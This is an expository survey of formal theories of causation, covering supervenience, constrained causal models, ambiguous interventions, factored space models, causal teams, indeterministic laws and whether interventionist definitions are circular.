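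The strictness has a drawback, though, which shows up in a long debate about mental causes. Suppose that a mental state M supervenes on a brain state P, meaning that M can't differ unless P does, and that P is sufficient to cause the person's next brain state. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that M then has no effect of its own. The usual test for direct influence seems to support his conclusion, because we can't change M while holding P fixed. But by the same reasoning, the temperature of a gas would cause nothing, since we can't change it while holding every molecule's velocity fixed.

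Woodward (2011) replies in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* that such arguments hold the wrong things fixed. Woodward (2022) adds in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* that an intervention on a higher-level variable changes its lower-level basis at the same time, and that this basis is not a confounder.

The usual definition of an intervention also has to change when variables are tied by definition. It requires that an intervention on X affect Y only through X. A diet that lowers total cholesterol does so by changing LDL or HDL, which themselves affect the heart, so no diet would count as an intervention on total cholesterol. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, follows Woodward in making an exception for paths that run through the variables on which X supervenes, here LDL and HDL.

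Stern and Eva propose letting an arrow stand for either direct causation or supervenience. Both relations give rise to the same kind of conditional independence. A surface's color and its electrical conductivity both supervene on its subatomic structure and are independent given that structure, just as the barometer reading and the storm are independent given the pressure. Much of the theory of causal graphs therefore carries over, but someone still has to specify which arrows are causal.

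### Causal models with constraints

Beckers and colleagues separate the two kinds of relation within a single model. Each model consists of variables with their ranges, structural equations for the causal relations, and a set of allowed assignments for all other relations. An endogenous variable no longer needs an equation. A solution must satisfy every equation and belong to the allowed set. An intervention sets the target variable to a constant, replacing its equation if it has one, and never changes the allowed set.

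In their first example, two researchers study heatstroke, one using degrees Celsius (TC) and the other degrees Fahrenheit (TF). The combined model has an exogenous variable U, two equations and a constraint:

TC := U

HS := 1 if TC ≥ 40, and 0 otherwise

Constraint: TF = 1.8 TC + 32

HS is 1 if the patient gets heatstroke. There is no equation for TF, since the constraint already determines it. The table shows what happens when U is 35.

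| Operation | TC | TF | HS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 95 | 0 |
| do(TC=40) | 40 | 104 | 1 |
| do(TF=104) | No solution | No solution | No solution |
| Disconnect TC, then do(TF=104) | 40 | 104 | 1 |

Setting TC to 40 replaces its equation, TC := U. TF then follows from the constraint, and the patient gets heatstroke. Setting TF to 104 leaves TC := U in place, so TC stays at 35, which is incompatible with 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The model then has no solution, so any statement about the result is vacuously true, including both "the patient gets heatstroke" and "the patient doesn't".

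The last row uses a new operation, disconnecting a variable, which means deleting its equation without replacing it with a constant. Only the constraints then limit the variable's value. With TC disconnected and TF set to 104, the constraint requires TC to be 40.

The difference between the two scales comes from how we wrote the model. We could have given TF the equation TF := 1.8 U + 32 and left TC without one. Setting TF to 104 would then work immediately, but setting TC to 40 would have no solution until we disconnected TF. Both models describe the same heat and the same patients, so we shouldn't infer anything causal from which scale has the equation.

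Disconnecting a variable is equivalent to trying all its values. A statement holds after we disconnect TC and set TF to 104 if and only if it holds after every joint intervention that sets TF to 104 and TC to some value. Only the intervention with TC = 40 has a solution, so the others make no difference. Beckers and colleagues add this equivalence to a modified version of Halpern's axioms for causal models and prove that the resulting system yields all the valid statements about models with finitely many variables and values.

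The operation is more useful when we can choose which variables to disconnect. Suppose the point with coordinates X and Y starts at X = 3, Y = 4, so that R = 5. In their model, each of X, Y, R and θ has an equation that keeps it at its previous value. To move the point to X = 4, we have to disconnect two of the other three variables, and each choice describes a different movement.

| Disconnected | Kept | Movement | Y | R | θ |
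|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R and θ | Y | Slide horizontally | 4 | 5.66 | 45° |
| Y and R | θ | Slide away from the origin | 5.33 | 6.67 | 53.1° |
| Y and θ | R | Rotate around the origin | 3 | 5 | 36.9° |

The rotation works only for values of X below 5, because the point can't be further right than its distance from the origin. "Set X to 4" is therefore an incomplete instruction, much as "set the depth to 4" was for the bathtub, where Mooij asked which equation the intervention replaces.

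### Ambiguous interventions

An incomplete instruction about cholesterol can affect health. Beckers and colleagues' larger model includes a third kind of cholesterol, VLDL (very low-density). Diet affects all three kinds. HDL protects the arteries, LDL clogs them, and VLDL does harm by raising the level of triglycerides, another kind of fat. Total cholesterol has no equation in the model, only the constraint that it equals the sum of the three. It is worth including because LDL is hard to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from the total, the HDL level and the triglycerides.

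Suppose a patient has HDL 50, LDL 120 and VLDL 30, for a total of 200. If we set the total to 220, the equations have no solution until we disconnect at least one of the three. If we disconnect only LDL, it rises to 140 and the arteries get worse, but if we disconnect only HDL, it rises to 70 and they get better. If we disconnect all three, any combination that adds up to 220 is a solution, so the model makes no single prediction.

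The example and the term "ambiguous" both come from Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. They use only HDL and LDL, each either low or high, and these made-up probabilities of heart disease:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 0.8 |
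| High | High | High | 8% | 0.3 |

Setting everyone's total cholesterol to medium could raise or lower the probability of heart disease, which is currently about 0.48 across the whole population. The probability becomes 0.1 if we do it with high HDL and low LDL, and 0.8 if we do it with low HDL and high LDL. Observing people whose total is already medium doesn't tell us the effect either. Their probability of heart disease is (0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8)/0.44, or about 0.61, which matches the result of neither intervention.

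A randomized trial would give a definite number, but Spirtes and Scheines call it misleading because it would depend on which drug or diet the trial used to change the total, and nothing in the data would show this. They would rather report the whole range of possible results, "can't tell", or an average based on how likely each method is. Dong stresses that the problem would remain even in a trial without confounding or random error.

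An intervention can also have an ambiguous effect on one variable and a clear effect on another. In a second version of the example, the probability of heart disease is 0.1 for a low total, 0.3 for a medium one and 0.8 for a high one, whatever the mix. Setting the total to medium then gives 0.3 by either method. But the example also contains a disease that depends on HDL alone, with probability 0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if it is low, so the probability of that disease still depends on the method. Dong concludes that we should ask whether a variable is a suitable cause for a particular study, rather than whether it can be a cause at all.

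Ambiguous interventions can also lead to errors in causal discovery. Suppose researchers measure only the total, heart disease, the disease that depends on HDL, and the disease that depends on LDL. If they assume that every intervention is unambiguous, then according to Spirtes and Scheines the data from the first version imply that changing the total affects neither the HDL disease nor the LDL disease. This is false, since anyone who changes the total changes HDL or LDL. Without the assumption, the correct output is "can't tell".

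### A vector, its mean and an effect of the mean

In the second version, heart disease depends on HDL and LDL only through the total, so we might draw arrows from HDL and LDL to the total and from the total to heart disease. By d-separation, this graph correctly implies that HDL and LDL give no further information about heart disease once we know the total. But the total also gives no further information once we know HDL and LDL, because we can calculate it from them. The graph doesn't imply this independence, since it has an arrow from the total to heart disease, so the probabilities violate faithfulness.

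No other graph would do better, as Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, show with a general example. Let X be a vector (a list of numbers that vary at random), let Y be the mean of these numbers, and let Z := Y + N, where N is independent noise. Then

1. X and Z are independent given Y, because apart from the mean only the noise affects Z.
2. Y and Z are independent given X, because the vector leaves nothing to learn about its mean.
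3. Z is not independent of X and Y together.

In any acyclic graph, d-separation obeys a rule called intersection. If Y separates X from Z, and X separates Y from Z, then X and Y together are separated from Z without conditioning on anything. A graph with the first two separations therefore cannot represent a dependence between Z and the pair X and Y.

In a graph on just these three variables, knowing the third variable never separates two that have an arrow between them. So the first statement implies that there is no arrow between X and Z, and the second implies that there is none between Y and Z. Nothing then connects Z to the other two, so the graph implies that Z is independent of both.

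Probabilities obey the intersection rule if every combination of values has a positive probability. Definitions make some combinations impossible, such as a vector of zeros with a mean of 1, so the rule can fail. The independences that violate faithfulness here hold for any distribution of the vector and the noise, whereas with the canceling effects of birth control pills or genes, a slight change in the numbers would restore faithfulness.

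### Factored space models

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a framework in which variables don't need to be nodes of a graph. They start with a finite number of factors, each with finitely many values. The factors vary independently. A state assigns one value to each factor, and the set of all states is the factored space. Every function of the state is a variable, so the vector, its mean and the sum of its first two entries are all variables in the same sense.

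The framework reframes Garrabrant's earlier theory of *finite factored sets*, which starts from the set of states instead. A factorization of that set is a list of ways to divide it into groups, such that any choice of one group from each division has exactly one state in common.

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. An arbitrary dependence model may have no single smallest set. In the original barometer model, for example, either the pressure or the reading is enough to determine the storm. A factored space always has a single smallest set, because if two sets of factors J and K both determine a variable, so do the factors they share. Suppose two states s and t agree on those shared factors. Since the factors can have any combination of values, there is a third state that matches s on J and t on all other factors. This third state agrees with s on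 J and with t on K, so the variable has the same value in all three states.

Learning something can connect factors that were independent, so histories change with what we know. Take the staircase light, with the switches x and w as factors and y := x XOR w. Once we know that the light is off, each switch's position gives away the other's, so the history of x given this knowledge should include both switches. For this reason, a set of factors J counts as generating a variable, given an event C, only if

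- J determines the variable within C, and
- C places no joint restriction on J and the remaining factors, so that every combination of a possible J-part and a possible remainder is in C.

The history given C is the smallest such set. In the example, C consists of 00 and 11. The set {x} determines x but fails the second condition, because combining parts of 00 and 11 can also give 01 and 10, which are not in C.

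Two variables are *structurally independent* if their histories have no factor in common. They are structurally independent given Z if, for each possible value of Z, their histories given that value have no factor in common.

We can check that this handles the mean correctly. Let the vector consist of two numbers X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1, and let the noise N also be 0 or 1. The factors are X₁, X₂ and N.

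| What we know | History of the vector | History of the mean | History of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | X₁, X₂ | X₁, X₂ | X₁, X₂, N |
| The vector | Empty | Empty | N |
| The mean is 0 or 1 | Empty | Empty | N |
| The mean is ½ | X₁, X₂ | Empty | N |

Z shares factors with the vector and the mean if we know nothing. The mean and Z share no factors if we know the vector, and the vector and Z share none if we know the mean. All three statements are correct.

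The main theorem of *Factored Space Models* is that X and Y are structurally independent given Z if and only if they are statistically independent given Z in every distribution in which the factors are independent. This theorem generalizes the one for d-separation, which concerns only nodes of a graph. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) restates the result within a more general theory.

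The condition has to cover every distribution because variables with overlapping histories can still be independent in some distributions. If switch w is up exactly half the time, x and y are statistically independent, even though x is a factor in both of their histories. If w is up 51 percent of the time, the light is on in 51 percent of cases when x is down and in 49 percent when x is up, so x and y are no longer independent. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that we don't have to check all distributions, because an independence is structural if it still holds after every sufficiently small change in the probabilities of the factors.

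### Does the history of a variable show its causes?

A variable X is before Y in "structural time" if Y's history contains all of X's history, and strictly before Y if Y's history also contains more. Each switch is strictly before the light. Garrabrant and colleagues show that, in spaces constructed from a causal graph, one node is strictly before another if and only if a directed path leads from the first to the second.

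The order depends on which variables we choose as factors. Switch x and the light y describe the four states of the staircase light as well as the two switches do, because every combination of x and y occurs and w = x XOR y. With x and y as factors, the light no longer comes after switch x, and switch w comes after both. We could also choose w and y.

Probabilities can sometimes decide between these choices. Suppose each switch is up 60 percent of the time, independently of the other. The light is then on in 60 percent of cases when x is down and 40 percent when x is up, so x and y aren't independent and can't both be factors. The same calculation excludes w and y. That leaves x and w as the factors, so we can infer from frequencies alone that the light comes after the switches. But if each switch is up exactly half the time, all three choices fit.

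The inference also assumes that there are two factors. A space with a single factor, whose values are the observed states, fits any distribution. The hidden eight-valued variable produced an alternative barometer model in the same way. The three graphs for the noisy barometer also give three factored spaces that fit the same data.

Structural time also doesn't separate causes from definitions. With HDL and LDL as factors, each is strictly before total cholesterol, although the total doesn't come about any later than its parts. If the pressure is the only factor in the barometer model, then the pressure, an accurate reading of it and the same pressure in other units all have the same history. The histories therefore don't distinguish the causal relation between the pressure and the reading from a change of units.

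### Interventions or a test of independence

Each framework gives up something that another one has.

| Framework | Variables tied by definition | Interventions | Test of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal models | Excluded by Woodward's requirement | do | d-separation |
| Causal models with constraints | Represented by the allowed set | do and disconnect | None |
| Factored space models | All functions of the factors | Possible if the space comes from a causal graph | Structural independence |

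Garrabrant and colleagues criticize models with constraints for having no counterpart to d-separation and for adding constraints to a fixed list of variables, whereas a factored space covers every function of its factors. But the central definitions of their own framework concern history, independence and time, and do not include an operation like do. A reformulation of finite factored sets adds such an operation for causal graphs. It converts a graph into a space of factors and defines interventions there, which provably lead to the same probabilities as in the graph.

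The noisy barometer example shows why this should work. The space that Garrabrant and colleagues construct from a graph has a separate factor for each variable and each combination of its inputs' values. The fork B ← P → S therefore has five factors: one for the pressure, two for what the barometer would read at normal and at low pressure, and two for whether there would be a storm in each case. To set the reading to 1, we fix both of the barometer's factors at 1. This doesn't affect the factors for the pressure and the storm, so the probability of a storm stays at 0.45, as it did for do(B=1) in the graph. Learning that the reading is 1 fixes only the barometer's factor for the actual pressure, so it also gives information about the pressure.

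This method works only for a variable with factors of its own. The total of HDL and LDL has none. We can set it only by choosing values for its parts, so the intervention is as ambiguous as before.

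## What must be added to dependence to obtain causation?

Baltag and van Benthem call a dependence accidental if it merely happens to hold in the current model, and essential if it continues to hold when the model changes in relevant ways. In a database, some regularities are rules that every new entry must obey, while others are only true of the entries so far. In the table of six restaurants, the name determines the location, and if the town requires every restaurant to have its own name, this will remain true when new restaurants open. Price and location together also determine the name, but they would no longer do so if a second cheap restaurant opened in the West.

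### Which changes are relevant?

Deleting assignments never destroys a dependence, so it can't separate the two kinds of dependence. Barbero and Yang note that this remains true when structural equations accompany the assignments. A test for essential dependences must therefore add or replace assignments.

Adding assignments has the opposite problem. Suppose D_X y holds, X does not contain y, and y has at least two values in its range. Changing only the value of y in any admissible assignment produces a new assignment that agrees with the old one on X but differs on y, so adding it destroys D_X y. If every addition counts as relevant, only trivial dependences such as D_x x are essential, and if no addition does, all dependences are. Which dependences are essential therefore depends on which additions we count as relevant, and a dependence model does not specify that.

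The natural way to get from dependence to causation is to add the states that interventions can produce. The table shows how this affects four dependences in the barometer model, where P is the pressure, B the reading and S the storm.

| Interventions on | Assignments added | D_P B | D_P S | D_B S | D_S P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| B | 010, 101 | Fails | Holds | Fails | Holds |
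| S | 001, 110 | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Moving the needle breaks the causal dependence D_P B, because the needle no longer follows the pressure, but it does not break the non-causal dependence D_S P. So to test whether a dependence of y is causal, we should add the states that result from intervening on any of the other variables, alone or together. For S, this gives the set {000, 010, 101, 111}, in which P still determines S but B does not. For P, it gives all eight assignments, so neither B nor S determines P.

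If we can set the other variables freely, the enlarged set is y's equation written out as a table, which Baltag and van Benthem's formula also needed. Any two assignments in this table that agree on every direct cause of y also agree on y. But if a set X of other variables omits a direct cause z, some pair of assignments differs only in z and y, so X does not determine y. The smallest set of other variables that determines y is therefore the set of its direct causes.

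The recipe makes essential dependence coincide with causal dependence, but only because we used the equations to decide which states to add. It also fails for variables that are related by definition. The Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures determine each other in every enlarged model, so their dependence is essential, even though it isn't causal. The recipe avoids this mistake only if we exclude such pairs from the model, as Woodward's requirement of independent fixability does.

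### Storing the equations with the assignments

Barbero and Sandu designed causal teams because a set of assignments cannot show which of its dependences would outlast an intervention. A causal team in their sense has four parts:

- a set of assignments
- a graph that lists the parents of each endogenous variable
- a range of values for each variable
- a function for each endogenous variable, from the values of its parents to its own value.

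All assignments must obey the functions, and a variable's parents must determine its value, but the functions may be incomplete. Suppose we know that the storm's equation uses both the pressure and the reading, but we have seen only the assignments 000 and 111. If we set the reading to 0 on a day with normal pressure, we know from 000 that there will be no storm. If we do the same on a day with low pressure, we need f(1, 0), which neither assignment gives us.

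Once the functions are specified, we can ask which dependences hold after every intervention. Barbero and Sandu call these invariant. In the barometer model, only the two causal dependences are invariant, out of six between distinct single variables. For example, D_B S fails after do(B=0), but D_P B still holds trivially because B is then constant.

In other models, some invariant dependences hold between variables with no arrow between them. If the reading sets off an alarm, the pressure determines the alarm after every intervention, although it affects the alarm only through the reading. If the needle is stuck at 0, the storm determines the reading after every intervention because the reading is always constant, although the storm has no direct or indirect effect on it. Barbero and Sandu therefore warn that a graph of invariant dependences may match neither direct nor indirect causation.

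Direct causation needs a different formula. Barbero and Sandu start from Woodward's definition, in which X changes Y while everything else is held fixed, but point out that it leaves open what the changed value of Y should differ from. They compare the results of two interventions. X is a direct cause of Y if there are values z for all the other variables, two different values x and x′ for X, and two different values y and y′ for Y, such that both of these conditionals are true:

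(others = z AND X = x) □→ Y = y

(others = z AND X = x′) □→ Y = y′

In one of their examples, the equations are Z := X and Y := X + Z, and the assignments to (X, Z, Y) are (1, 1, 2), (2, 2, 4) and (3, 3, 6). With Z held at 1, changing X from 1 to 2 changes Y from 2 to 3, so X is a direct cause of Y. The assignments alone could not show this, because X never changes in them while Z stays the same.

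The language has no quantifier meaning "there are values", so the full formula lists every choice of values and joins the cases with "or". For P and S in the barometer model, it has eight cases, because B has two values and the values of P and S can each be ordered in two ways. Variables with larger ranges need a longer list, so no single formula defines direct causation in all models.

### What a dependence atom adds

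The languages of causal teams also contain dependence atoms, so a single formula can combine claims about interventions with claims about dependence. Barbero and Yang give complete proof systems for two such languages. They also show that a formula containing only values, interventions, and the ordinary "not", "and" and "or" is true in a causal team exactly when it is true at each assignment taken alone. We can't check a dependence atom this way, because every dependence holds trivially at a single assignment.

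A dependence atom describes the possibilities that have not been ruled out, whereas the truth of "X is a direct cause of y" depends only on the equations. Learning that the staircase light is off makes its two switches dependent on each other but does not change any direct cause.

An intervention can also change a dependence between variables. Barbero and Sandu give a team with an arrow from X to Y and a separate variable Z, whose two assignments to (X, Y, Z) are (1, 2, 1) and (2, 3, 1). Z does not determine Y, since Z is 1 in both assignments but Y differs. Setting X to 1 turns both assignments into (1, 2, 1), so Z now determines Y. The intervention changed the relation between Y and Z, although Z has not changed and has no influence on Y. The usual definitions of cause consider only changes in the value or probability of a variable, so they do not cover this effect.

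In these languages, dependence is global. Nkoy favors a local alternative, a logic called CFD that adds interventions to Baltag and van Benthem's logic. Nkoy finds that CFD leaves several metaphysical problems about causation unsolved, and proposes studying interventions on sets of causal models instead of single models. Even in the local setting, correlation almost never implies causation.

In *Thinking About Causation*, Barbero and colleagues add knowledge. Their model contains the equations and a set of assignments that a person considers possible, and their language can express what the person knows and how that changes when the person learns something. For example, if Billie doesn't know whether a sprinkler's circuit is closed, Billie also doesn't know whether pushing the button would have started the sprinkler. Billie considers two assignments possible, and after do(button=1) the sprinkler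 runs in one but not in the other. If Billie then saw it running, that would rule out the second assignment, and Billie would know that the circuit was closed.

The causal information is still in the equations, and Barbero and colleagues assume that Billie knows them. They also assume that Billie would know about the intervention, which is reasonable for someone imagining it but less so for a bystander.

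### Laws that allow several outcomes

Each structural equation so far returns a single value. Many laws, such as the law that a tossed coin lands heads or tails, only narrow down the outcome. Halpern suggested in 2000 that causal models could include such laws, and Barbero (2026), in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, works out the details without probabilities. A variable's law is then a relation that lists the values the variable may take for each combination of its parents' values. An intervention sets the values of its target variables, keeps every other variable that is not downstream of a target at its actual value, and lets each downstream variable take any value its law allows.

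The usual test for arrows, which is meant for deterministic equations, can fail when a law allows more than one outcome. In one of Barbero's examples, Bob tosses one of two coins. B is the coin he tosses, 1 or 2, and O is the outcome. The law allows heads and tails for either coin, so changing B never changes the list of allowed outcomes, and by the usual test B would have no influence on O. But suppose Bob tossed coin 1 and got heads. If we make him toss coin 2, or even coin 1 again, tails becomes possible. Barbero concludes that B is a cause of O.

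Three notions that coincide for deterministic equations without unused arrows now come apart:

- X is a *parent* of Y if the model lists X as an input of Y's law.
- X is a *direct cause* of Y if, in some state that the laws allow, there are values for the other variables such that setting X as well as them leads to a different range of possible values for Y than setting only them.
- X is a *non-dummy input* of Y if it is a parent and changing X alone can change the list of values that the law allows for Y.

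Barbero proves that every non-dummy input is a direct cause. Every direct cause is a parent, provided that every law always allows at least one value. Some parents are not direct causes, however, and some direct causes are dummy inputs, such as Bob's choice of coin.

A parent need not be a direct cause. Suppose Bob also chooses a hand, H, and the law allows both outcomes for every combination of coin and hand. Barbero's proof uses a law of this form. To test whether B is a direct cause, we first set H, which counts as a new toss and so already makes both outcomes possible. Setting B as well doesn't change which outcomes are possible, so B is not a direct cause, and by the same reasoning neither is H. The law therefore has two parents and no direct causes, although forcing a new toss can change the outcome.

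This result depends on the rule that every intervention on a parent produces a new toss. Sander Beckers's *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) also allows several outcomes but keeps the actual outcome whenever the parents keep their actual values. Under this rule, if Bob tossed coin 1 and got heads, do(B=1) leaves heads as the only possible outcome. In the example with two parents, setting H to its actual value changes nothing, and switching the coin then makes tails possible. B and H would therefore each pass Barbero's test for a direct cause under Beckers's rule.

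Barbero argues for a new toss because we usually treat a mechanism's future behavior as a guide to what it would have done. This reasoning fits an experimenter who is about to repeat the toss. Beckers's rule fits better when we ask what would have happened on the original occasion, since an intervention that changes nothing should leave a known result unchanged. Barbero accepts a similar principle for variables that are not downstream of the intervention. For example, if Bob tosses a coin on one planet while Alice stands still on another, we should assume that the coin would have landed the same way if Alice had jumped.

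### What makes an equation causal?

A causal team stores causal information but doesn't explain what makes it correct. In the barometer model, S = P and S = B both hold in every solution, but only S = P gives the mechanism of the storm.

For Pearl, a structural equation describes a separate mechanism that could be changed or disabled while the others continue to work. This is why a few equations can predict the results of many interventions. With three two-valued variables, we can leave each variable alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, which makes 3³ = 27 possible interventions, including doing nothing. The equations B := P and S := P, together with the two possible pressures, predict the results of all 27. With ten such variables, there would be 59,049 interventions. A list of dependences would need a separate entry for each one, because it doesn't show which mechanisms each intervention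 leaves unchanged. The requirement that mechanisms be separate is hard to apply when they don't correspond to single variables, as in the bathtub, where we could set the depth by replacing any of three equations.

Woodward sets a weaker requirement in *Making Things Happen* (2003): a relation between X and Y is causal if it remains stable under at least some interventions on X. It does not have to be an exceptionless law, and we don't need to know the mechanism. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight hanging from it. This relation fails once the weight is heavy enough to bend the spring out of shape, but below that limit we can use it to control the spring's length. S = B does not meet the requirement, since it fails as soon as someone moves the needle. Stability can also come in degrees, which suits biology and economics, where few relations hold under all conditions.

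Both answers describe what would happen if someone intervened. In *A Theory of Structural Determination* (2016), J. Dmitri Gallow instead starts from a relation of structural determination and explains interventions and counterfactuals in terms of it. Gallow argues that the truth of a model's counterfactuals is not what makes the model correct. If it were, it would be hard to guarantee that we can change the model's relations independently of each other, which the use of structural equations requires and structural determination does guarantee.

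Counterfactuals don't always follow the causal direction. "If there had been no storm, the pressure would have been normal" is a sensible thing to say when reasoning from effect to cause. Anyone who builds equations from counterfactuals must exclude this reading, usually by adding that an intervention prevented the storm. One advantage of starting with determination is that the direction is already settled. However, this adds a further relation that we can't observe apart from the counterfactuals it supports.

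*How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (Eelink, Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2025) approaches the question through Aristotle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing why. In Aristotle's example, planets, unlike stars, do not twinkle. We can validly infer from this that they are near, but it is not why they are near. We can also validly infer from their nearness that they do not twinkle, and this inference does give the reason. A dependence between nearness and twinkling supports both inferences equally.

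In the theory of Eelink and colleagues, an explanation gives knowledge why only if it starts from facts that need no explanation within the field and then follows causal rules. In their example, clouds bring rain, a sensor turns on a sprinkler beside a road when it is sunny, either the rain or the sprinkler makes the road wet, and a wet road is slippery. Someone who sees rain can infer that it is cloudy and that the sprinkler is therefore off. This gives them knowledge that the sprinkler is off, but not knowledge why, because the inference runs from the rain back to its cause.

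The main claim is that predicting the effect of an intervention requires knowing why variables have the values they do. A road that can be wetted by rain or a sprinkler is a good test of this. Only two states are possible, cloudy with rain and sunny with the sprinkler on, and the road is wet in both. Because wetness is constant, every variable trivially determines it, and it appears to depend on none in particular. But if someone turns the sprinkler off on a sunny day, the road will be dry. We can work this out from the rules for what makes the road wet, but not from the two states alone.

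However, the theory takes the direction of each rule as given. In it, whatever explains a statement also explains everything that logically follows from that statement. If we take a temperature in Celsius as a starting fact and treat the conversion formula as part of logic, the Celsius temperature explains the Fahrenheit one. Knowing why something is true, in this sense, is therefore broader than knowing its causes.

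### Is it circular to define causes by interventions?

Woodward calls X a cause of Y if a possible intervention on X would change Y. But intervening on X means causing X to change, so the definition seems circular.

Defining causation by intervention is not circular within a model, because the operation do(X=x) replaces one equation with another, and we can calculate the result without a concept of cause. Barbero and Sandu's formula recovers the direct causes from the equations, but it does not establish whether the equations are right. The circularity objection therefore still applies when we ask what an intervention is in the world.

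Woodward's answer is a list of conditions. Suppose a hand sets the needle of a barometer, and we want to know whether the needle affects the storm. The hand must move the needle and override the pressure's usual control over it. It must not affect the storm except through the needle, and its movements must be independent of the storm's other causes, such as the pressure. These conditions include many causal claims, but not the claim that the needle affects the storm, so we can test that claim without assuming the answer.

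The result can be trusted only if the other causal claims are correct. If an experimenter sets the needle of the noisy barometer low exactly on low-pressure days, storms follow 80 percent of the low settings and 10 percent of the normal ones. Someone who wrongly thinks that the experimenter's choice of setting is independent of the pressure will conclude that the needle has a large effect on storms. If a coin flip decides the setting instead, storms follow 45 percent of both the low and the normal settings.

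Testing whether the coin is independent of the pressure would take another experiment, which would rest on further causal claims, and so on. Eelink and colleagues recount Aristotle's argument about a similar regress in science. If every fact needed a demonstration, the demonstrations would either go on forever or run in a circle, and neither would explain anything, so some knowledge must come without demonstration. Similarly, experimenters accept that air pressure does not influence a coin flip because of everything else they know about coins, without running another trial. They could be wrong, but they can make this judgment without already knowing whether needles cause storms.

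With indeterministic laws, the circularity appears in the formal definitions themselves. Barbero notes that we find a variable's direct causes by intervening, but must already know which variables are downstream to calculate what the intervention does. In Bob's first example, he chose only a coin, tossed coin 1 and got heads. If the model lists the coin (B) as a parent of the outcome, do(B=2) makes tails possible, so B is a direct cause. If the model doesn't list it, the outcome isn't downstream of B and stays heads, so B is not a cause. The law allows the same pairs of coin and outcome in both models. Barbero avoids the circularity by making the list of parents part of the model. This isn't necessary for deterministic equations, because the function itself shows which inputs make a difference.

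So the charge of circularity succeeds against anyone who hopes to define causation in non-causal terms, which Woodward does not claim to do. Barbero and Sandu review earlier attempts at such a definition. David Lewis analyzed causes through counterfactuals, and counterfactuals through the similarity of possible worlds, which critics found metaphysically dubious. Others used probabilities. Nancy Cartwright proposed that a cause raises the probability of its effect in all background conditions of a certain kind. A weaker version requires only that cause and effect be dependent given certain other factors.

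It is hard to say which factors to hold fixed. When pressure moves a needle and the needle sets off an alarm, we must not hold the needle fixed, or the pressure will seem to have no effect on the alarm. When birth control pills affect thrombosis both directly and by preventing pregnancy, we must hold pregnancy fixed to see the direct effect. The needle and pregnancy both lie between the cause and the effect. To decide whether to hold such a variable fixed, we need to know whether the cause also affects the outcome by another route, which is itself a causal question.
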